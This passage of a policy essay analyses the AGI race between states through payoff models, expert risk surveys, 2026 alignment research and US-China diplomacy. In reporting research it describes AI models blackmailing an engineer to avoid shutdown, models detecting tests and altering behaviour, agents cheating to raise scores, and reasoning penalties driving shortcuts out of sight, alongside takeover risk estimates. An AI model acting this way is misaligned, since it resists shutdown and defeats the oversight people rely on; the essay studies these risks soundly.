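The model needs some adapting to an AGI race. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and that the project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. States are selfish and care very much who wins, so one that goes ahead may have estimated the risk correctly but want supremacy more than the others do. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the general point that the curse need not follow when values differ. But if states have similar values, the first to race will still tend to be the one with the lowest estimate of the danger. If they differ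 in how much they trust themselves over their rivals, the first will tend to be the one that most exaggerates its own superiority.

Tan presents his formula as a version of the curse, but the curse comes from errors, and a state could have a saviour premium while being right about both projects. Together, the two make a state's trust in its own safety work suspect, because under the formula the most overconfident state has the strongest reason to hurry.

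The post itself includes the objection that people acting alone have often done good, as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. This is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule. It has less force here because doctors could have gone back to their old habits if Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, while a state that wrongly trusted its safety work might be unable to undo the mistake.

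The early history of the atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat. Although he understood the weapon correctly, he had misjudged the rival, and a state that relies on the saviour premium could make the same kind of mistake about q₂.

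### What experts think the risk is

A state might begin with expert opinion to check whether its confidence is justified. Many experts have given their views, but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys, of 2,778 AI researchers, and asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results and reports on a similar question put to the audience of a Harvard event. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers.

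Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave shorter-term estimates the same month, speaking as a private citizen. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports his Toronto lecture, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with him from a week later.

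| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2026 | Audience at Harvard, before the event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| November 2026 | 241 AI models | Same as in 2023 | Median 10% |
| November 2026 | Christiano | Takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
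| November 2026 | Christiano | Takeover within three years, at full speed | "something like a coin flip" |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about existential risk, so its high estimates are weak evidence of what experts think. The AI models' estimates vary much less than people's do, with 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so the estimates from the 241 models are far from independent.

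The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey reports a median of 5% for each of its questions about extinction except one, which had a median of 10%. That question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. Such a failure is only one of the ways AI could cause either outcome, so its probability should have been no higher than the total for all of them. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many of them had no settled number in mind.

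Other researchers doubt that the field is very concerned about existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked thousands of AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 4.0% named alignment and control and 3.4% named existential risk. These answers are compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about harms that seem almost certain.

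*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent individuals' estimates of the probability of doom, which range from 10% to 99.9%. It warns that these estimates often have no time frame, define doom differently and make different assumptions about how developers and governments will respond. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found no expert consensus on the likelihood of losing control, but broad agreement that AI at the time could not yet cause it. Christiano's estimates show that at least one leading researcher has moved far from treating the danger as remote.

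### Why these estimates do not settle the bet

If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing alone is a losing bet when the risk of ruin is above 10%. The 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% is below that threshold, and its mean of 16.2% is above it. A government that considers each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it reflects how high the high estimates are. But a government that wants to race can find many qualified people who put the risk below 10%.

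The survey also measured something different from what a state needs to know, which is p, the chance of losing control *if* it builds AGI in a race. The researchers gave the overall chance of a catastrophe, including futures in which nobody builds anything dangerous. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will ever arrive, and that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, would answer 5% if they believed p was 10%.

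Christiano's estimates are closer to what a state needs, because he distinguishes between ways of developing AI. He told Patel that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Dividing 10% by one-third to get a p of 30% would be a mistake, because the 10% allows for the possibility that developers will slow down, while the one-third assumes they won't.

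None of the surveys asked how much safer a careful project would be than a hurried one, but that difference determines whether racing is worthwhile when the alternative is a mutual slowdown. They also didn't ask whether an American project would be safer than a Chinese one. An expert who puts the risk at 50% for both gives a state no reason to believe that its own project would be safer.

The same problem affects models that take their risk estimates from surveys. Roussel and colleagues justify their 15% risk from racing by citing one survey in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and an earlier one that put the total probability of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice between such figures, but it isn't calculated from them, and neither survey was about a state that races.

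### What the alignment research of 2026 measured

A government might prefer evidence from its laboratories to opinion. Alignment research made progress in 2026, and some results would encourage a state that trusts its own engineers.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that when researchers placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, some did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) revisits this problem. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5.

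Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on examples of good conduct reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the reasoning behind the conduct reduced it to 3%. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas also worked, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as training on imitations of the test. Those dilemmas were quite different from the test, so the model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass it. Training on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

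The study measured how often models misbehaved in scenarios that people had written and could judge. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that made a million important decisions might misbehave 3,000 times. This calculation assumes that the decisions resemble the test scenarios, which they may not when a system is much more capable and has real power.

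The results also depended heavily on the kind of training. A state would have to know in advance which kind would still work on a far more capable system, and it can't be sure of that from tests of existing models.

#### Can AI do the safety research?

The best reason to expect safety research to keep up with a race is that AI could do most of it. In August, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that AI agents had reduced ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and kept improving those that worked. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and the target, and the humans closed 20%. The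 agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

This is strong evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. But it concerns failures that researchers had already identified and could score automatically, which allowed the agents to learn by trial and error. A state building superintelligence would also have to worry about failures that nobody has identified, and it might get only one trial. Its system would also be far more capable than a model 4.7 times larger than a small one.

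*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that relying on automated research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage the work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to the paper's post version, the pieces of evidence in a safety case may share the same errors, because the agents have the same training and the studies rely on the same assumptions.

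Safety checks can offer much less protection if they share a blind spot. Suppose a state runs five checks on a dangerous system, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the checks are independent, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance of a blind spot common to all five, and that otherwise each independently misses the danger 12.5% of the time. Each check still has a 30% chance of missing the danger, but all five now miss it 20% of the time. A government that looked only at each check's record and assumed the checks were independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 80.

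People may also struggle to tell whether the research is any good. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports on three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled work, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and the scores often didn't measure what the researchers cared about. Three cases can't show how common these problems are, but a racing state would have less time than Arcadia's researchers to find them.

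#### When the measure stops working

A score can improve a great deal while the behaviour it is meant to measure hardly changes. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in its work and mentions 80 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then penalises it for every mention, and afterwards it takes 90 shortcuts and mentions 20. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by 75%, which would look like a great improvement to anyone watching only that number, but unmentioned ones have risen from 20 to 70.

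A careful developer could discover the mistake by comparing the reasoning with what the model did, but this gets harder as the work becomes too complex for people to check. AI systems can also detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano said in a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

None of these studies gives a value of p for a superintelligent system. Each measured how often existing models did something undesirable under particular conditions. To estimate p from those rates, a state would have to know how they change with capability, how new situations differ from the tests, and how likely a single failure is to become irreversible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there can be no decisive evidence either way until sufficiently capable systems exist, which is too late for a state deciding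 whether to race. Pessimists also can't point to an experiment showing that control will fail. Patel summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. This is an informed judgement about p, and several approaches together might do better.

### Would the state act on bad news?

Much safety work consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which reduces the risk only if the developer is prepared to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this using a model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. A developer can learn from tests that it is about to build something it can't handle, but it then needs what Carlsmith calls "capability restraint", the ability to hold back.

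Suppose half of the systems a state might build are unsafe, and its tests detect 80% of those without ever raising a false alarm. If the state abandons every system that fails, it will deploy an unsafe one 10% of the time. If it deploys regardless because its rival is close behind, it will do so 50% of the time, as if it had run no tests. The tests are equally good in both cases, so to estimate q₁ a state has to predict its own conduct under pressure as well as the skill of its engineers.

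The leading state may still have some reason to trust its own safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that frontier AI helps safety research, both by giving researchers more powerful systems to study and by doing some of the work. The leading state may therefore have the best chance of learning how to control AGI. But this advantage makes its project safer only if it takes the time to use what it learns. If it publishes its findings, other countries benefit too.

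The leader also has to keep its systems from being stolen. Christiano told Patel that if a developer delayed a powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve.

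The possibility of theft weakens the argument that a more careful state should race. If a careful state builds the most capable AI and a careless rival steals it, the rival may deploy it under lower safety standards, and sooner than it could have built anything comparable. The risk to everyone then depends on q₂, however good the first state's safety work was.

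## Do governments discount the risk?

A government's actions in a race depend on how its officials see the risk. If they think p, the chance of losing control, is tiny, or if they care little about D, the damage, the danger won't deter them, even when it ought to make winning alone a losing bet. Roussel and colleagues accept that choices depend on the perceived harm of losing control, and they argue that this perceived harm is rising. Sceptics expect governments to give that harm little weight whatever researchers tell them.

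### Disbelief

Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence because no official has any experience of it. Some scholars are doubtful too, including Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

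Disbelief in superintelligence ought to make a government less interested in the prize as well as less afraid of ruin. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence is possible, V and D both shrink to a tenth, and the threshold V/(V + D) stays where it was. But AI also brings ordinary economic and military gains that don't depend on superintelligence. Suppose those gains are worth 1 and arrive first, controllable superintelligence would be worth another 10, and ruin would cost 90. Let p be the chance of losing control if superintelligence does arrive:

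| Chance the government gives to superintelligence being possible | Racing alone is worthwhile if p is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | any risk is acceptable |

A government in the last row will race for the ordinary gains whatever it is told about p, so better evidence about alignment wouldn't change its decision. Evidence that superintelligence is close might change it.

### A near defeat and a distant disaster

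A government can believe that misalignment is dangerous and still delay acting on it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the risk of domination by a rival "immediate" and the risk of misalignment "prospective". Officials who see the risks this way will discount misalignment more heavily.

Discounting can greatly raise the threshold for racing alone if ruin would come long after victory. Suppose a government gives each year 20% less weight than the year before, and that ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good. If victory would come in two years and ruin in ten, ruin counts as only 1.5 times as bad, and the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. If ruin would come just one year after victory, it still counts as about seven times as bad, and the threshold rises only to 12%.

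Impatience matters much less if defeat by a rival and loss of control would come at about the same time, as they probably would in an intelligence explosion. A government that fears defeat within two years because AI is about to improve very fast has little reason to think loss of control is ten years away. It may think so anyway, because it can see a rival's new models and data centres but not the goals a future system will have.

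### Short terms and contests at home

If the danger is spread over many years, each leader faces only part of it. Rendall makes this argument about nuclear weapons in a 2026 journal article, which he summarises in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. He thinks nuclear deterrence will fail eventually but probably not soon. Present leaders and citizens therefore get most of its benefits, while later generations and other countries bear most of the expected harm. Every generation could be tempted to keep relying on deterrence for the same reason, until it fails and war comes.

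He suspects that AI may be similar, and borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, except for the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Suppose AI development has 20 steps, each with a 3% chance of disaster. The country's total risk is 46%, but a leader in office for four of the steps faces only an 11% risk and can take credit for the gains from those steps.

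Voters might correct this if they demanded caution. Roussel and colleagues collect several polls that suggest they are worried:

| Year | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction |
| 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity |
| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable |

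These polls asked different questions, so they can't show that concern is growing. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban, and two of Roussel's co-authors belong to the institute. A larger problem is that people can believe in a danger without voting on it. Rendall reports that many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found two reasons in 1986. People saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment was an immediate problem, and they thought they could do nothing about nuclear war. Rendall adds that politicians with limited terms seem to take the same view.

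Domestic politics can also push a government towards racing. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party is also competing to keep the presidency, and that its best strategy for doing so may be bad for the country in the long run. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, and compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

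### When only relative position counts

A government might understand the danger perfectly and still ignore it, if it cares only about how it compares with its rival. Catalini and colleagues write such a state's security as

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ (psi), the rivalry coefficient, is greater than zero. They also assume that alignment work slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses for safety while its rival carries on therefore becomes less secure, and both states cut alignment work to the minimum. The formula has no term for the harm that misaligned AI might do.

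With the harm added back in, a disaster that harms both states by the same amount, L, changes a state's security by −L + ψL. At ψ = 1, the state's own loss and its rival's cancel, so its security stays the same. If ψ is above 1, the state considers itself better off after the disaster.

Applying the same preferences to the RAND example from earlier shows how they affect the race. There, a country that races alone expects 8 − c and its rival expects 4 − c, and each expects 6 if both hold back. If each country subtracts ψ times the other's payoff from its own, the comparison becomes

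T − R = 2(1 + ψ) − c(1 − ψ)

A government that cares about its position relative to a rival has more to gain from speed, because finishing first also keeps the rival from doing so. It also gives less weight to harm that both would share, because the rival suffers too.

| Rivalry coefficient (ψ) | Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once c exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 38 |
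| 1 | no cost is enough |

At ψ = 1 the game is zero-sum. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then equally good for both countries, so neither has a reason to want a treaty. Catalini and colleagues call their arms race a prisoner's dilemma, but if racing adds equally to each country's capability, their formula gives a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1. When ψ is below 1, both countries do better if both race than if both hold back, a game known as deadlock.

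It is hard to believe that any government would hold these preferences when the outcome is extinction. Extinction would reduce both sides' capability to zero, giving each a score of zero. At ψ = 1, a state that is behind has a negative score, so the formula ranks extinction above second place. States usually want to be stronger than their rivals because they want to survive, and a state with that motive can't be indifferent to extinction. Concern for relative position could explain why governments neglect an accident that damages both economies, but it is a much weaker explanation for neglecting extinction.

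### Threats to humanity and threats to the nation

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that the great powers can agree on extraordinary measures when leaders treat a danger as a threat to humanity, but that leaders put their own power first when they treat it as a matter of national security. Cooperation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

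Sears thought that which view prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the domestic groups pressing each view, and political leaders' own beliefs. He tested this on attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

Rendall's account of the bomb builds on Sears's work. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. People disagreed at the time about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity at all. By the time most people accepted the threat, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, and giving them up would have required major sacrifices.

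The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rivals can agree to give up a dangerous technology, although the Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme after signing. The United States had little to lose by agreeing, since it had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and had a nuclear arsenal to rely on. An agreement on AGI would be harder to reach, because officials who want to win the race think winning would bring enormous gains.

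There are only three cases, and one of them isn't over. Sears's theory also allows for success if the conditions change, so it doesn't imply that governments will always discount a shared danger. But it suggests that convincing them the danger is real won't be enough while they fear each other more than the danger.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The leaders of one earlier weapons project, the atomic bomb programme, seriously considered that it might destroy the world. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to work on the theory of the bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran that part of the programme.

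In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that they agreed the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think that such an explosion was impossible. The essential calculation compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy that the region would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

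According to an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower. By the earlier formula, someone with this threshold considers ruin about 333,000 times as bad as victory is good. Someone with the ratio of nine used in many of the examples above would have gone ahead at a risk of 10%.

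Probably no one applied such a threshold. The 1946 paper compares energies and gives no probability like three in a million. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition had never been possible, so there was no probability to weigh. Compton's memoir doesn't mention the number either, and his demand for a firm conclusion is stricter than accepting a small risk. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have been trying to give a layperson some idea of how sure the physicists were.

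Even so, the case counts against the claim that people in a race never stop to check. The physicists thought Germany might be ahead of them, and they still took the question seriously. But the check took little effort, since a few theorists could do it while everyone else carried on. The answer was also reassuring, so nobody found out whether the United States would have given up the bomb over a risk of 1%. The decision seems to have stayed mostly among scientists. A government worried about losing control of AGI can't ask for a comparable calculation, and the precautions could delay it by months or years.

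### What the American government has said and done

Roussel and colleagues base their optimism partly on what governments did after the warnings of 2023. That October, President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The next month, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes.

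In the United States, this trend ended when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on his first day. On 14 September 2026, he declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and rejected the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He compared such fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that a week later he was still mocking the warnings and promising to speed up work on "super intelligence".

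ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump, besides calling the risks a hoax, considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. The second claim implies that there is some danger to guard against. A president who thinks he can handle the danger personally may race as readily as one who thinks it is imaginary, but it would take different evidence to change his mind.

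Trump's tone shifted over the autumn. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

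By November, Trump was treating the danger as something to manage, but not at the risk of losing the lead over China. That is close to what Sears's theory would predict, but it is also a big shift from "hoax" in two months. The creation of the task force is harder to interpret. Trump put the head of the intelligence services in charge, which shows that he considers superintelligence a matter of national security, but not whether he is more worried about the AI or about the Chinese.

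Some members of Congress give the risk far more weight. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. The bill has not become law, and a ban on American development alone would still leave the country exposed to a rival's system.

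### What China has said, and whether it is racing

Chinese officials have mentioned loss of control more readily. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, calls for keeping AI under human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2024), from a Chinese standards committee, lists the risk that AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (September 2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal of the danger with concern in Europe and China.

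Official language is weak evidence of what a government will do. A state that is behind has an obvious reason to recommend caution to the leading state. "Human control" may also appeal to the Chinese Communist Party for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence, since the Party wants to control what Chinese companies' AI can tell people.

China's conduct is more informative, but it is unclear whether there is a race to explain. The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia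 to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

China could have a secret project, and the absence of public evidence is less reassuring there because the government controls so much information. Its leading companies also have their own ambitions. Alibaba, for example, has a plan for superintelligence.

If China really isn't racing, fear of losing control is only one possible reason. It may not have enough advanced chips. Or its leaders may doubt that superintelligence is possible and prefer to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices, which was the emphasis of the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan. In that case, China could join the race quickly if its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near.

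### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026, and their accounts differ in how much weight they can bear.

| Date | What was reported | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September | A bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement after a summit |
| November, Shenzhen | A need for some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
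| November, Shenzhen | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary |

Axios reported the first in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump's remarks and the Chinese account appear in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent's claim is the most specific of those made in November, but Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks contained it (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

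The military commitment would also address a different problem, since having a general approve every strike that an AI recommends does not stop a company from training a system that nobody can control. The Chinese phrase could cover loss of control, but it is too vague to require anyone to do anything. The incident channel is perhaps the most useful result, because it could help each side tell an accident from an attack and does not slow either side down. Holding such talks suggests that governments think the risk is above zero, but it does not show that they think the risk is high.

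### What people do in simulated races

Simulations offer another way to see how people in power might treat the risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, they negotiate, act openly or in secret, and invest in making AI more capable or safer. A team that reaches the most advanced AI usually rolls dice to determine whether that AI is safe, with odds that depend on the safety research the team has done.

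The players tended to put safety off. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves, then hurried to buy the missing safety research near the end. Government teams mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI had caused. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued AI that could transform society. When governments did take strong action early, they sometimes moved on to other issues in later turns.

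In the games, American elections made long-term plans harder to keep. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements, while the Chinese teams acted more consistently to reduce the risk. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was cheating.

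The study is weak evidence about real governments. Three facilitators produced the findings from their own recollections, with written records of only 17 games. They had also helped to design the game, and some of the results follow from its rules. For example, the designers scheduled elections every two turns, and dice help to decide who wins. The players were mostly students and professionals, and no lives were at stake.

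Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited largely from people interested in AI risk, which limits the results but also makes them more interesting. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These people had heard the arguments about losing control, and many presumably accepted them, so it is hard to attribute their decision to race to ignorance.

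### Why racing does not prove disbelief

A government may race to build AGI even if it fears the result could be ruinous. If its rival is already racing, holding back might not make it any safer, and it may trust its own safety work more than its rival's. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre has no doubt that military leaders meeting behind closed doors ask how to get AGI first, and not how to avoid its risks. Outsiders can't check this, and even if he is right, a leader who was terrified of the technology might ask the same question.

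A government's conduct is much stronger evidence of its beliefs when its rival is holding back than when its rival is racing too. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to dismiss the risk or take it seriously, and that a dismissive government always races. If the rival is racing, a serious government might race nine times out of ten, so seeing the government race raises the chance that it is dismissive only from 50% to 53%. If the rival had verifiably stopped, and a serious government would race only two times out of ten, the chance would rise to 83%. In practice, neither Washington nor Beijing has been certain that the other was holding back.

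Leaders' statements are not much better evidence. A president may call the danger a hoax because he believes it is one, or because he wants to reassure investors, please voters or convince a rival that he won't back down.

Precautions that barely slow development are better evidence of how seriously a government takes the risk, because even a state in a close race can adopt them. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service in early 2025 led to the dismissal of most federal employees working on AI, including on its safety. Keeping the safety staff would hardly have slowed American companies down. The cuts targeted recent hires across the whole government, so they weren't a judgment about AI risk, but an administration that was seriously worried about losing control would probably have exempted the safety staff. However, the White House has also proposed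 research on interpretability and control, and obtained commitments on safety controls and audits from six companies. Together, these actions suggest that the government gives the risk some weight, but much less than it gives to staying ahead.

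## What would rivals need to believe to hold back?

In an assurance game, each state does what it expects its rival to do. Whether both hold back or both race therefore depends on how much they trust each other.

### How much trust is enough?

In the RAND example, a country that holds back gives up the speed gain, g, whatever its rival does. It avoids the cost of a race, c, only if its rival holds back too, because one racer is enough to expose both countries to that cost. If h is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when hc is greater than g, or

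h > g/c

The table gives this threshold for the original speed gain of 2 and for the gain of 5 that results if a country sees losing the race as a disaster (B = −10).

| Cost of a race (c) | Trust needed if g = 2 | Trust needed if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races regardless | Races regardless |
| 3 | 67% | Races regardless |
| 4 | 50% | Races regardless |
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 5% | 13% |

A larger risk therefore means that a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back. Once c is more than twice g, a country that has no idea what its rival will do should hold back. But if it is certain that its rival will race, h is zero and no value of c is large enough to justify holding back. Fear of the rival raises g, which increases the trust needed.

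Katzke and Futerman make the same point without a formula. They argue that the wider the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will cooperate, and that the dangers of superintelligence make this gap very wide. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradicts their description of the game. If the 2 goes to the racer instead, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to hold back too.

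### When a state builds out of fear

Even a state that understands the danger may build. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, the United States does so because it fears a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence, which it considers as bad as ruin, more than its own 10% risk of losing control. Several changes in belief would reverse this choice:

| What the United States believes | Harm if it builds (certain ruin = 100) | Harm if it holds back | Choice |
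|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 20 | Build |
| Its own risk of losing control is 15% | 15 | 20 | Build |
| Its own risk of losing control is 25% | 25 | 20 | Hold back |
| China is only 5% likely to build | 10 | 5 | Hold back |
| Building has a 12% chance of starting a ruinous war | 21 | 20 | Hold back |
| Chinese dominance is a quarter as bad as ruin | 10 | 6.5 | Hold back |

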